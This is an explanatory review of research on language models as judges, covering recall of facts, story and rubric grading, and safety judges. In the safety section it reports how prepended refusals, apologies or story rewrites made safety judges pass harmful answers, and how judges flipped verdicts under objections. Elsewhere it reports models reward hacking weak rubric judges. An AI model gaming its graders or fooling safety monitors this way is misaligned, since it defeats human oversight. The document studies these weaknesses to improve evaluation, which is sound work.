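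A few worked examples are a much weaker substitute. Farrag showed judges each program's actual and expected outputs on the examples in its description. This lowered the false rejection rate by 1.5 percentage points, but with corrected reference verdicts the effect was too small to distinguish from zero.

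## Factual questions

To check whether Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club, a person has to remember it or look it up, whereas a programmer can check a test's expected output by working it out again. Researchers call a model *closed-book* when it must answer from memory, without searching the web or reading a document. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) defines *arbitrary facts* as those where the answer to one question gives no clue to the answer to another. For example, knowing a thousand people's birthdays doesn't help predict another person's.

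Factual questions have definite answers, so researchers can score a judge reliably, but a model judging without reference material has no procedure for checking an answer. If judging were easier than answering only because the judge doesn't have to search for a solution, that advantage should disappear here. Song and colleagues expected this, reasoning that a model can answer a trivia question only if its training covered the fact, and that asking it to check its answer would add little.

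### Conflicting results

They tested their 21 models on 3,610 questions from Natural Questions, a set drawn from real web searches. Qwen-2 72B answered 41% correctly, and filtering its answers by its own verdicts changed this by at most 0.3 points. No model gained as much as one point, and a few lost about two. However, the reported results all use the quick method (the probability of the word "Correct"), which had also given erratic results in arithmetic.

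In *SELF-[IN]CORRECT*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found much the same when models answered each TriviaQA question several times and then chose the best of their own answers. GPT-4-turbo's accuracy was 79.9% for a random answer and 80.1% for the chosen one. Only two of the 14 models improved by a statistically significant amount, LLaMA-2 70B by 3.2 points and GPT-3.5 by 2.1. But models were much more accurate at choosing answers than at generating them when the researchers replaced the wrong candidates with answers to unrelated questions, which were easier to reject than the models' own plausible mistakes.

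Oh, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *The Generative AI Paradox in Evaluation*, reported that models were worse at judging TriviaQA answers than at giving them. Three models answered 905 questions and judged one another's answers, along with those of Vicuna-13B, a weaker open model. GPT-4 answered 88% of the questions correctly, but only 80% of its verdicts were right. For GPT-3.5 the figures were 79% and 62%. PaLM-2, an older Google model, was the exception, with 66% and 70%.

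But a judge that accepted every answer would have scored about 64% on the answers GPT-4 judged, 67% on those GPT-3.5 judged and 71% on those PaLM-2 judged. Only GPT-4 clearly beat this baseline, and PaLM-2, the apparent exception, did no better than it. On questions it had answered correctly itself, PaLM-2 accepted 84% of other models' wrong answers.

Most of the drop came from Vicuna's answers, on which GPT-4's judging accuracy fell to 64% and GPT-3.5's to 33%. Vicuna often added new questions after answering, and the judges marked such replies inconsistently. GPT-4's verdicts on the other models' answers were right 87% to 88% of the time, about as often as its own answers were right. But GPT-4 also failed to accept about 8% of its own correct answers, which Vicuna's replies don't explain.

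### Teaching models invented facts

Nobody outside the companies that build language models knows how often a given fact appeared in a model's training data. Davidson and colleagues controlled this by inventing 150 facts on subjects such as medicine, politics and religion, and writing ten training sentences for each. One invented fact is that a drug called Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease. They trained a small and a larger model from each of four families (Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Phi-4 and Llama 3.2) on these sentences, which were all statements and included none of the test questions. The models had between 3 and 14 billion parameters. After each pass through the sentences, the researchers asked each model to name the cure and to judge whether a given cure was right.

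All eight models learned to judge answers before they learned to generate them. At some stages of training, a model judged well above chance while its generating score was near zero, a difference that guessing cannot produce. Generating usually caught up with more training, although the gap lasted throughout training in the smaller Phi-4 model. The training loss, which developers watch to see how well a model predicts its training text, fell steadily and did not show when the gap opened or closed.

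The test may have made judging look somewhat easier than it was. The false statements described by Davidson and colleagues pair an invented drug with a real disease, as in the claim that Hoibalbali cures malaria. A model can reject that claim using facts about malaria, without recalling which invented drug goes with which invented disease.

Next, the researchers trained the models on about 1,000 sentences of unrelated facts from Wikipedia. The models soon lost most of their ability to produce the invented facts. Their ability to judge those facts declined more slowly and levelled off at a higher score, particularly in the larger models and those that had trained on the invented facts for longer. The gap between producing and judging facts can reopen when a model learns something else.

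In the last experiment, the researchers changed the answer in every training sentence and continued training. The models then gave the new answer when asked the question, but when asked to judge answers, they affirmed both the new one and the old one, which Davidson and colleagues call a "multi-verse" state. No training sentence had stated that the old answer was wrong. Both answers can be true, as when a disease has two cures, but a model that learned of a new prime minister in this way might go on confirming the previous one. Real news articles also often name a new office-holder without stating that the old one has left.

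### Share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers

Davidson and colleagues could not retrain commercial models, so they compared facts that people write about more often with facts they write about less. They asked GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 models for daily closing values of the S&P 500 share index, scores of NBA basketball games and winning numbers in the Mega Millions lottery, all from 2002 to 2024. The index gets the most coverage and the lottery the least, and recent events generally get more than older ones.

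The false statements differed only slightly from the true ones. A closing value was off by up to 2%, a score by one to ten points, and a lottery draw had two of its five main numbers changed. These are the results with low reasoning effort, averaged over the three subjects. All columns are percentages except the last, which is in percentage points.

| Model | Answers right | True statements accepted | False statements rejected | Balanced accuracy | Balanced accuracy minus answers right |
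|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 45 | 82 | 64 | 73 | 28 |
| GPT 5.4 Mini | 30 | 71 | 54 | 63 | 33 |
| GPT 5.4 Nano | 0 | 49 | 29 | 39 | 39 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65 | 82 | 83 | 83 | 18 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62 | 89 | 75 | 82 | 20 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 36 | 78 | 56 | 67 | 31 |

Davidson and colleagues conclude from the last column that the gap between judging and generating widens in smaller models, which developers train to imitate larger ones. But Nano has the largest gap in the table and judges less accurately than a coin toss. Guessing gives a much higher score on judging than on generating, so the gap can grow even while judging gets worse.

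The results by year suggest three regimes, depending on how much a model has read about an event. With very little exposure, it can neither produce the fact nor judge a statement about it. With more, it can judge statements but often can't produce the fact, and with enough it does both well. Older events mostly fell into the first two regimes and recent ones into the third. Models reached the third regime earliest for the share index and never fully reached it for the lottery.

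Recalling a basketball score requires no search, so the middle regime shows that a gap can exist without a search problem. The lottery draws show that there may be no gap even when a question has a definite answer. The winning numbers are public, but for the oldest draws the models could neither produce nor recognise them. Unable to remember or calculate the numbers, Gemini 3.1 Pro based its verdict on why someone might be asking. For one draw from 2002, it reasoned that statements in such prompts usually come from accurate records, and so accepted the numbers. In another case it guessed that the numbers were a test of whether it would make things up.

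Partial memory may explain much of the middle regime, although Davidson and colleagues did not test this. If a model recalls each of five lottery numbers independently with probability 0.6, it can produce all five only 8% of the time (0.6⁵). But if someone changes two of the numbers, the model recalls at least one of the two original numbers 84% of the time, which is enough to reject the false version.

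The practical benefit depends on what the user already has. Suppose two friends disagree about the score of a game from around 2013, and one of them is right. GPT 5.4 could produce the score for such games 50% of the time. It accepted 80% of true scores and rejected 88% of false ones, so if it judged the friends' claims separately, it would accept only the right one 70% of the time, only the wrong one 2% of the time, and both or neither about 27% of the time. Davidson and colleagues contrast this with the "coin flip" of asking for the score directly. However, the friends could toss a coin themselves if the model named a score neither had proposed, or if it accepted both claims or neither. They would then settle on the right score about 75% of the time by asking for it directly and 84% of the time by having the model judge their claims, an advantage of about nine points for judging.

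The models also had some trouble with superseded facts. Davidson and colleagues asked whether a given song had held a given rank in a given week on the Billboard Hot 100, a weekly chart of popular songs. Models were less likely to reject a wrong song if it had held that rank the week before or after than if it was a random song from the top ten. This fits the experiment with updated facts, but models might also confuse neighbouring weeks because their charts are similar.

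### Can exposure explain the conflict?

Davidson and colleagues suggest that Song and colleagues found no gap because the models tested had seen the facts often enough to close it. But Qwen-2 72B answered only 41% of the questions correctly, and a model that had seen the facts that often should have done much better. The explanation could still be right if the model had fully learned roughly 41% of the facts and had not learned the rest at all, because neither group would produce a gap.

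Results from the other models make this unlikely. Accuracy on Natural Questions ranged from 6% in the smallest model to 46% in one of the largest, and no model had a gap of even one point. If larger models learn facts that smaller ones have only partly learned, some of the 21 models should have had many facts in the middle regime.

A difference in method may explain more. Davidson and colleagues showed their judges true statements, whereas Song and colleagues had each model filter its own answers. A model in the middle regime may recognise the right answer when someone else supplies it but never produce it, in which case filtering has no right answer to keep.

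*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence that this happens. The researchers drew 1,000 answers from each of three small models to each of about 1,700 closed-book questions, such as who wrote a given book or manufactured a given vehicle. For every model and type of question, the probability the model gave to an answer being true ranked right answers above wrong ones more reliably than its probability of generating that answer. For example, when asked who makes the Volvo B58, a bus, Gemma 2 9B gave a probability of 76% to "BMW" and 1% to "Volvo". When asked to judge answers, it gave "Volvo Buses" a 98% chance of being true. However, it also gave "BMW Group" 98%, so it recognised the right answer but could not reject the wrong one.

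The researchers also trained a simple classifier to predict from a model's internal activity whether an answer was right. On 9% of questions, the classifier ranked the right answer above every wrong one, although the model had never produced it in 1,000 attempts. Using the classifier to choose among the model's own answers raised average accuracy only from 21.2% to 23.7%. When the researchers added the right answer wherever it was missing, accuracy with the same classifier reached 32.0%, so most of the possible gain depended on answers the model had not generated.

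This could reconcile the near-zero gaps with the results of Davidson and colleagues, but it doesn't explain why a model would judge worse than it generates, a question they leave open. They suggest that the "Generative AI Paradox" of West and colleagues concerns a different kind of task, but Oh and colleagues used ordinary trivia. Guessing and Vicuna's messy replies explain much of the apparent paradox in Oh and colleagues' results. They don't explain why GPT-4 rejects some of its own correct answers, which is puzzling because a model that has seen a fact often enough to state it should also be able to recognise it.

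### Recall in newer models

Some facts that a model seems to lack are stored but hard for it to recall. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. It counted a fact as stored if a model could supply it when given the passage that preceded it in the original text. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95% to 98% of the facts. The paper's test of knowledge also required a model to answer four questions about each fact, two of which reversed the direction of that text. Without reasoning first, the strongest models failed this test on roughly a quarter to a third of the facts.

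The reversed questions show the difference between recall and recognition especially clearly. A model may have been trained on text saying that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk, and then be asked which famous band played its first gig there. Nearly all the models did worse on such questions than on the direct ones. GPT-5 recalled 83% of its stored facts in the original direction and 74% in reverse. In multiple-choice form, the reversed questions were no harder than the direct ones, and for nine of the models they were easier. The models had stored the connection between the band and the club, but were worse at producing the band's name when given the club than at recognising it.

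Calderon and colleagues found that reasoning before answering recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that models trained to reason had stored but could not recall directly. Davidson and colleagues had found that more reasoning barely changed models' scores for generating answers. However, they compared low effort with medium effort, while Calderon and colleagues compared reasoning with none, so a little reasoning may bring most of the benefit. In Davidson and colleagues' tests, extra effort mainly changed how readily models accepted statements as true. With medium effort, GPT 5.4 Mini accepted 91% of true statements, up from 71% with low effort, but rejected only 43% of false ones, down from 54%.

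## Creative writing, advice and research reports

Whether a short story is good can't be looked up like the answer to a trivia question. A researcher who wants to know whether a model judges stories better than it writes them must decide whose opinion counts. Motwani and colleagues, who made the most direct measurement of the gap between judging and generating in open-ended work, used a stronger model's judgments as the standard.

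### A model choosing among its own stories

In its best-of-N version, the generation-verification gap is the average quality of the answer a model picks from N of its own answers, minus the average quality of a single answer, with quality scored from 0 to 1. A model has a gap by this measure if the difference is positive for some N.

Two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, wrote N stories for each prompt. Each model then compared every pair of its own stories and kept the one that won most often. GPT-5.2 judged the chosen stories against ordinary ones. For both models, the chosen stories won more than half the time, even when N was 2, and the win rate rose with N. The 8B model had the higher win rate at every N.

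The rise with N adds little, since any judge with some skill does better with more stories to choose from. The effect of size is more interesting but has two possible explanations. For N = 2, Motwani and colleagues prove that the gap is the average of

|Δ| × (q − ½)

where Δ is the difference in quality between the two answers and q is the probability that the judge prefers the better one. If two stories typically differ by 0.2 and the judge is right 60% of the time, the gap is 0.02. It doubles if the judge is right 70% of the time, but also if the stories differ by 0.4. The 8B model may therefore be a better judge, or its stories may vary more in quality. Song and colleagues separated these explanations in arithmetic by having models judge one another's answers, but Motwani and colleagues had each model judge only its own stories.

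### Quality or shared taste?

The result also depends on how GPT-5.2 judges fiction. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5.2's preferences with those of people on several hundred pieces of creative writing. GPT-5.2 agreed with people 52.7% of the time, where guessing would score 50%. On 46% of the pairs, it changed its verdict when the order of the two pieces was swapped. Its agreement with people on those pairs counts as exactly 50%, so it matched people on only about 55% of the rest.

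If GPT-5.2 were that unreliable on Qwen's stories, and its errors were independent of Qwen's, it would have hidden a gap rather than created one. By the earlier formula, a reference that is right 52.7% of the time shrinks a 20-point advantage to about one point. So either GPT-5.2 was much more reliable on Qwen's stories, or the two models share preferences that readers don't have.

The first explanation is plausible because the pairs were unusually hard. They came from *Beyond Correctness* (2025), which excluded texts with errors and pairs that differed greatly in length. This left differences in creativity, style and emotional force.

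There is also evidence that language models share a taste in stories. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) collected ratings of 100 stories by people and 100 by five language models, from raters who were not told who had written them. Human raters gave the two groups almost the same average for creativity, 3.16 out of 5 for the human stories and 3.27 for the AI stories. A model judge gave the human stories an average of 4.90 and every AI story a 5. It rated the AI stories significantly higher on all eleven qualities, while people did so on only two, authenticity and elaboration.

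Among the human stories, the rank correlation between the judge's ratings and people's was 0.31 for elaboration, 0.23 for creativity and 0.01 for surprise. The judge's creativity ratings were most closely related to its elaboration ratings, while people's were more closely related to qualities such as novelty, surprise and value. If Qwen picks its most elaborate story and GPT-5.2 also rewards elaboration, the chosen stories will win more than half the time whether or not readers prefer them. Nobody showed the chosen stories to readers, so the size of this effect is unknown.

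### Why training against a fixed rubric stalls

Motwani and colleagues did consult readers about a later experiment, in which they trained Qwen3-4B on its own judgments. They started with *Rubrics as Rewards*, in which a judge scores each answer against a rubric and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. When they applied this method to stories, the score rose steadily to near its maximum, but the win rate against the untrained model soon levelled off at around 55% to 65%.

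One cause is that the generator learns to write what the judge rewards, which only partly matches what makes a story good. Motwani and colleagues showed this by training each model on a single criterion, such as plot coherence. Performance on that criterion kept improving for 200 training steps, but overall quality peaked at about step 100 and then declined. The model trained on the full fixed rubric repeated phrases in its stories more than the original model did. One of its stories had a string of stray symbols where a newspaper's name seemed to belong.

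A second cause is that nearly all answers to the same prompt eventually score close to the maximum. Training depends on differences between those scores, and few differences then remain.

A single overall verdict also gives little information about any one criterion. Motwani and colleagues calculate that when two stories are closely matched and a rubric has K equally weighted criteria, comparing them overall gives 1/K² as much information about one criterion as comparing them on that criterion alone. For their 13 criteria, that is 1/169.

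*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* found that stronger judges reduced reward hacking but did not end it. In medicine and science, training with weak judges produced large gains that stronger judges did not confirm. The weak judges gave credit for meeting part of a criterion, or for points that an answer only implied. Stronger judges could not prevent reward hacking where the rubric failed to mention an important fault.

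### A rubric that grows

Motwani and colleagues' remedy changes both the scores and the rubric. A frozen copy of the original model compares eight stories in pairs, and each story's reward on a criterion is the share of the other seven that it beats. The average reward is therefore always one half, however good the stories become. Training starts with one criterion, whether the story follows the prompt, and adds another every 100 steps. The newest criterion gets half the weight and the earlier ones share the rest, so the rubric changes before the generator has learned to exploit it.

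They also tested each change separately. The first results column gives the win rate over the untrained model on FictionBench, a set of story prompts, as judged by GPT-5.2. The other two give the improvement on HealthBench, a set of health conversations in which each question has its own scoring rubric. Several medical professionals had checked every criterion used for the last column.

| Training method | Stories won (%) | Health advice, all (% gain) | Health advice, checked criteria (% gain) |
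|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rubric, scores | 57.5 | 8.3 | 7.5 |
| Fixed rubric, comparisons | 69.6 | – | – |
| Growing rubric, scores | 55.7 | 13.4 | 23.9 |
| Growing rubric, comparisons | 73.9 | 14.6 | 25.4 |

In fiction, most of the gain came from replacing scores with comparisons. A growing rubric without comparisons did no better than the fixed one, and introducing the criteria in random order worked at least as well as the planned progression from plot to originality. In health advice, most of the gain came from the growing rubric, and comparisons added little. Motwani and colleagues suggest that this is because health criteria are easier to check. A judge can give a meaningful score for whether an answer lists the side effects of a treatment, but whether a plot is clear is harder to score, and having a second story for comparison helps.

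The method also helped larger models more. After training, a 0.6B Qwen model beat its original version 54.6% of the time and a 14B model did so 75.2% of the time, with GPT-5.2 again as the judge.

### What readers preferred

Three professional annotators each compared 500 pairs of stories, one by the trained Qwen3-4B and one by the original model, without knowing which was which. They preferred the trained model's story 70.5% of the time. All three agreed on 70.8% of the pairs, so any two of them agreed on about 80% on average. They didn't systematically favour longer stories.

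This is good evidence that Qwen's judgments reflected something readers value, because training on a purely mechanical taste should not have produced stories that people liked so much better. GPT-5.2 preferred the trained model's stories about as often as people did (69% to 74% of the time, depending on the benchmark), so it is a more credible reference for these stories than you would expect from the 52.7%. But GPT-5.2 and the annotators could still have disagreed about individual stories, and the study doesn't report how often they chose the same one.

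The human result is much weaker evidence of how large the original gap was. A small advantage in judging could accumulate over the 1,300 training steps. The researchers also supplied a rubric of 13 criteria, including writing-class advice such as "show, don't tell", so part of the improvement may come from those criteria. To measure the original gap, readers would have to compare stories the untrained model picked with ones it didn't pick.

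The annotators also did not read stories from the model trained on a fixed rubric, so the evidence that the new method beats the old one in fiction comes entirely from model judges, which did not agree on every measure. Claude 4.5 Opus preferred the new method's stories to the original model's in 59.2% of comparisons, but gave them a slightly lower average score when scoring each story separately (40.0 against 40.8 out of 100).

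### How well judges match readers

*Beyond Correctness* presents a benchmark of 1,800 pairs of texts in English and Chinese, from poetry to advertising copy. Trained annotators scored each text, and a pair entered the benchmark only if at least two of three annotators favoured the same text. Fourteen language models, asked only to pick the better text, agreed with the annotators 53.9% of the time on average. The best result was 68.7%, by Doubao-1.5-Pro on the English pairs.

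A much smaller judge, built on a 7B Qwen model and trained to reason before choosing, scored 81.8% in English and 73.3% in Chinese. The researchers conclude that judging taste may require explicit reasoning, but their other results make this doubtful. Two judges of the same type, built on different models, scored only 56.8% and 62.5% in English, and general models that reason at length did no better than those that don't. The 81.8% score shows that the annotators' preferences were predictable, but it doesn't explain why this judge could predict them.

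Judges do better when the texts are less carefully matched. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) used 2,480 comparisons between stories posted on Reddit. Claude 3.7 Sonnet agreed with readers' preferences 73% of the time, and judges trained on such preferences reached 78%. Stories on a public forum probably differ more in basic competence than texts screened for errors, and the judges may be recognising that difference.

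Scores on an absolute scale tend to match people's judgments less well. *Creativity Benchmark* (2025) found that model judges' rankings of marketing ideas typically correlated at 0.35 or less with those of human panels, and that changing the judge often changed the ranking. In *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation* (2025), the correlation between human and model scores was 0.159. The judge gave at least 4 for both logic and originality to only 3 of the 153 pieces of writing that people considered creative. That judge was far too strict and the one in Tutone and colleagues' study far too generous, so a high or low score means little unless you know how strict the judge tends to be.

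A judge can be very consistent and still be a poor guide to human opinion. Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, had two small judges score 300 answers three times each. LLaMA-3-8B gave exactly the same score all three times for 97.3% of the answers, and Qwen2.5-7B did so for 92.3%. Their scores had correlations of only 0.275 and 0.340 with the average of nine human annotators. This is how the correlations varied by subject:

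| Subject | LLaMA-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Factual knowledge | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| Instruction following | 0.46 | 0.15 |
| Mathematics | 0.03 | 0.51 |
| Reasoning | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| Writing | 0.16 | 0.13 |

Both judges did badly on writing, but LLaMA did even worse on mathematics, and neither could judge reasoning. With 60 answers in each subject, the correlations for writing can't be distinguished from zero. GPT-2, a tiny, old model, wrote all the answers, and both judges are well behind current models, so the study is better evidence that consistency and accuracy can differ than of how much they differ today. The annotators' scores had an average correlation of 0.967 with one another, which is surprisingly high for work that includes writing.

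### Checking one criterion at a time

Models look far better as judges when someone has already decided what a good answer must contain. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) asked 18 models whether a long research report, or the full record of a coding agent's work, met a single criterion. On research reports, Gemini 3.1 Pro had a balanced accuracy of 94.7%, and human annotators averaged 94.5%. On coding agents' work, GPT-5.4 scored 89.4% and people 90.5%. The comparison slightly favours people, because the reference verdicts came from resolving disagreements between the annotators' own labels.

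These figures don't cover taste, because Peng and colleagues removed criteria that called for a subjective preference. They also removed criteria that nobody could settle from the evidence provided. Together, these were about 6% of the original criteria. Two independent groups of annotators agreed on the remaining criteria 90.4% of the time.

In the two main kinds of remaining error, judges accepted work that met only part of a criterion or rejected work for missing something the criterion didn't require. In one case based on a real example, a coding agent had a hidden instruction not to reveal passwords and similar data. It refused to reveal a key but quoted the instruction in its refusal. The judge was asked whether the agent had kept its hidden instructions private, and wrongly said yes because it had kept the key private. The mistakes made by Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7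 overlapped by an average of only 16% on reports and 21% on coding, so a second judge could catch many of the first one's errors. Asking judges about four or five criteria at once lowered every tested model's score on coding, often by ten points or more.

A rubric doesn't help equally with every kind of writing. Chen and colleagues tested eight judges (seven models, one of them with and without reasoning) on long texts, using human experts' verdicts as the reference. These are the judges' average rates of agreement with the experts, in percent:

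| What the judges assessed | Without a rubric | With a rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Research reports in plain text | 54.8 | 70.8 |
| Research reports with original formatting | 41.8 | 47.9 |
| Structure of scientific surveys | 54.5 | 61.8 |
| Content of scientific surveys | 58.1 | 49.4 |
| Insight in medical reviews | 51.6 | 47.6 |
| Creative writing | 57.7 | 57.8 |

Judges also had to match any ties in the experts' verdicts, so guessing can score below 50%. Rubrics raised agreement with the experts on reports and on structure, made no difference in creative writing, and lowered agreement on the content of surveys and on medical insight. Breaking a judgment into criteria seems to work when the criteria describe something visible in the text, but it doesn't give a judge the expertise to tell whether an insight is valuable or the taste to tell whether a story is moving.

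Experts and models also apply the same criteria differently. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), three experts assessed each of 100 samples of research plans. When the experts found that a plan failed a criterion, model judges agreed 89% to 98% of the time, but the judges also failed plans that the experts would have passed, probably because they gave less credit for partly meeting a criterion. GPT-5-Thinking agreed with the majority of experts about which plan was better overall 75.3% of the time (κ = 0.44), while Claude 4 Sonnet agreed 50% of the time. In *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science* (2026), GPT-5.1 agreed with human annotators about which of two research proposals was more original 72.4% of the time, though with only about 60 verdicts the true rate could be more than ten points higher or lower.

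A judge can miss that a long, polished report fails to answer the question. One user in Chen and colleagues' study asked how to simulate an electric field around a catalyst when the orientation of the molecule is uncertain. The report, about 12,000 tokens long, covered the software and its commands in detail but addressed the orientation problem in only a few sentences. Qwen3-Max gave it 9.26 out of 10, while the human score was 5.87.

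## Safety judgments

Safety judgments, like judgments of research reports, depend partly on what anyone can see in the text and partly on expertise. Suppose someone asks a model whether to move their pension into a friend's new company. A *safety judge*, a model that assesses such exchanges, may have to decide whether the answer refused to help, whether acting on it could do harm, and whether its warnings were adequate. A refusal is easy to spot, but assessing the advice requires some knowledge of pensions, and somebody has to decide how much warning is enough.

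*Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour et al., 2025) describes two main uses for language models' safety verdicts. Developers use them to score safety tests, which produce too many answers for people to read, and to filter a model's answers while the public is using it. A lenient judge makes a model look safer than it is in tests and lets harmful answers through a filter. A strict judge causes a filter to block harmless answers.

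### Violent requests and regulated advice

Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, tested whether judges give the same verdict when only the language changes. They collected 50 requests for advice in regulated fields, such as finance, or for decisions about people, such as whom to hire. They adapted each request to five other places and cultures, making 300 in total, and added 56 requests about violence, self-harm, crime and similar subjects. GPT-4o-mini answered every request, and they used Google Translate to translate the requests and answers into French, Arabic, Farsi, Telugu and Hindi.

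Six judges then answered six yes-or-no questions about each answer: whether it refused, was safe, was helpful, explained itself, gave warnings, and took account of cultural cues in the request. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha (α), which corrects for chance as κ does but can handle more than two sets of verdicts. This is how well each judge agreed with itself across the six languages about whether answers were safe:

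| Judge | Advice, same verdict (%) | Advice, α | Overt harm, same verdict (%) | Overt harm, α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 87.3 | 0.46 | 94.7 | 0.80 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80.0 | 0.58 | 93.8 | 0.76 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98.1 | 0.51 | 97.4 | 0.79 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 98.8 | 0.29 | 95.5 | 0.75 |
| Command-A | 98.7 | 0.09 | 94.6 | 0.37 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100 | – | 84.6 | 0.50 |

By α, every judge with two scores was less consistent about advice. By raw agreement, only Gemini and Haiku were.

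Gemma's verdicts on advice matched almost 99% of the time and still earned an α of only 0.29, because it called nearly everything safe. The two figures imply that it called about 0.9% of the answers unsafe, and two sets of verdicts with that rate would agree 98.2% of the time by chance. Another way to read α is to look at the alarms. If a judge calls a share p of answers unsafe, the chance that an answer it flags in one language is also flagged in another is

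p + α(1 − p)

This figure is about 30% for Gemma on advice. For Gemini it is about 53% on advice and, if "unsafe" was also the rarer verdict there, 83% on overt harm. Raw agreement is misleading for a filter because the alarms are what matter. But Gemma's α is imprecise, since it rests on only about 16 alarms among 1,800 verdicts. The best evidence that advice is harder to judge comes from Gemini and Haiku, which were less consistent on advice by both measures.

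GPT-4o-mini, which had also written all the advice, gave all of it the same verdict in every language, so its α is undefined. A judge that always gives the same verdict is perfectly consistent but useless as a filter. The study had no human verdicts to compare with, so it measures consistency, not correctness. A judge that catches a dangerous answer in English but misses it in Hindi therefore scores lower than one that misses it in both.

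The comparison between the two groups is also weak because GPT-4o-mini refused most of the overtly harmful requests, so the judges mainly had to recognise refusals, much as on RewardBench 2. Vishnubhotla and colleagues conclude that judges identify overt harm more reliably, but their test included few overtly harmful answers.

Judges agreed with one another much less about advice than about overt harm. On whether the English answers were safe, α was 0.60 for overt harm and −0.04 for advice, slightly worse than chance. Much of the disagreement seems to come from Haiku, which called most of the advice unsafe on the grounds that a language model shouldn't give such advice in regulated fields. The others called most of it safe. This is a disagreement about policy, which more skill at reading answers would not resolve. Judges also seem to have had their own stable standards for warnings. Five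 of the six were fairly consistent across languages about whether advice contained warnings (α from 0.66 to 0.83), but agreement between judges in English was only 0.13.

The researchers also read some of Gemini's verdicts in English and Hindi. GPT-4o-mini had sometimes predicted a person's credit score in a single sentence, without a disclaimer. Gemini rated one such answer safe in English but rated its Hindi translation unsafe because it lacked a warning. Gemini was generally better at assessing what an answer contained than at detecting what it left out. Judges of factual answers have the same weakness.

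### Apologies, stories and other changes of wording

In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) gave 11 judges pairs of nearly identical answers. One answer in each pair began with an added apology saying the chatbot could not respond, then responded anyway. The correct verdict was a tie, but nine judges favoured the apologetic answer. The apology shifted preferences by up to 98%, with the largest shift in GPT-4 Turbo. Cohere's Command R preferred the answer without the apology, while the larger Command R Plus recognised nearly all the ties.

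This test magnifies small biases because the two answers differ in no other way, so even a slight preference can decide the verdict. In a more realistic test, the judges compared answers from different models, and the researchers added the apology to all of one model's answers. That changed the model's win rate by at most 15 percentage points, while changing the order of the answers changed it by up to 29. Longer wording made almost no difference, though it is often suspected of swaying judges.

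The same judges agreed with the majority of three trained annotators on 62% to 71% of pairs, and on fewer than 60% when the subject was self-harm. Ties were allowed, so guessing could score below 50%. Judges that agreed more with the annotators were not reliably better at ignoring irrelevant wording. If most of the safe answers in a test begin with an apology, a judge can match the annotators just by looking for apologies. A panel of three judges, chosen partly for their opposing biases, was less easily swayed by irrelevant wording than most single judges, but was still affected by it.

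Eiras and colleagues had a model rewrite each of 50 harmful and 50 harmless answers as bullet points, as news and as a story. Human verdicts on the rewritten answers matched the original labels at least 99% of the time. Four open models built to judge safety were less consistent. Rewriting answers as stories raised the share of harmful answers missed from 12% to 36% for the HarmBench judge, from 50% to 70% for ShieldGemma and from 2% to 12% for WildGuard, but lowered it from 4% to 2% for Llama Guard 3. Bullet points slightly improved the accuracy of all four. People can also exploit such weaknesses.

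Newer judges differ widely in how easily added text changes their verdicts. In *Style Over Substance*, Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026) added fixed sentences to 600 otherwise unchanged answers. A brief refusal placed before a harmful answer turned 19.9% of GPT-4o-mini's correct "unsafe" verdicts into "safe", but only 0.4% of Claude Haiku 4.5's. Of two models built for safety judging, Llama Guard 4 changed up to 12.3% of its correct verdicts, depending on the added sentence, and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b changed at most 1.2%.

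GPT-4o-mini's mistakes were largely due to its instructions. When Zhou and colleagues told it to ignore tone and grade only the harmful content, the rate of these mistakes fell from 19.9% to 1.7%, so it could evidently recognise the harm. The added refusal changed 46% of its correct verdicts on disinformation but none of its 17 on malware and hacking. With so few verdicts, the true rate for malware and hacking could be as high as about 16%, so this is only weak evidence that judges are more reliable on code than on prose.

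Rewording a judge's instructions can change its verdict, even when the meaning stays the same. In one example from *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026), an AI agent tried to collect prices from a competitor's website without checking the terms of service. A Claude Haiku model judged this unsafe when the policy used "must not" and safe when it used "is prohibited from". *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) found that equivalent descriptions of the judge's role, such as "senior AI safety evaluator" and "seasoned content safety specialist", also led to quite different rates of harmful verdicts. The study had no reference verdicts, so it can't show which wording was more accurate.

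*Jagged Judges* (2026), a study from Meta, tested judges including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Most of the tasks concerned safety or toxicity, and the researchers chose items that judges were likely to be unsure about. Trivial changes, such as repeating the question or adding random characters to the instructions, altered 2% to 9% of verdicts. A single message disputing the verdict had a much larger effect on some judges. GPT-5 changed 32% of its verdicts and Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed 26%, compared with 7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

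When judges changed their verdicts under pressure, most of the changes were for the worse. We would expect this if most first verdicts are right and the objections contain no new information, but it means a judge's willingness to reconsider doesn't show that it is judging carefully.

### How often judges match people

Claude Sonnet 4.6 agreed well with people (κ = 0.86) on whether answers contained harmful content of practical use, according to *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026).

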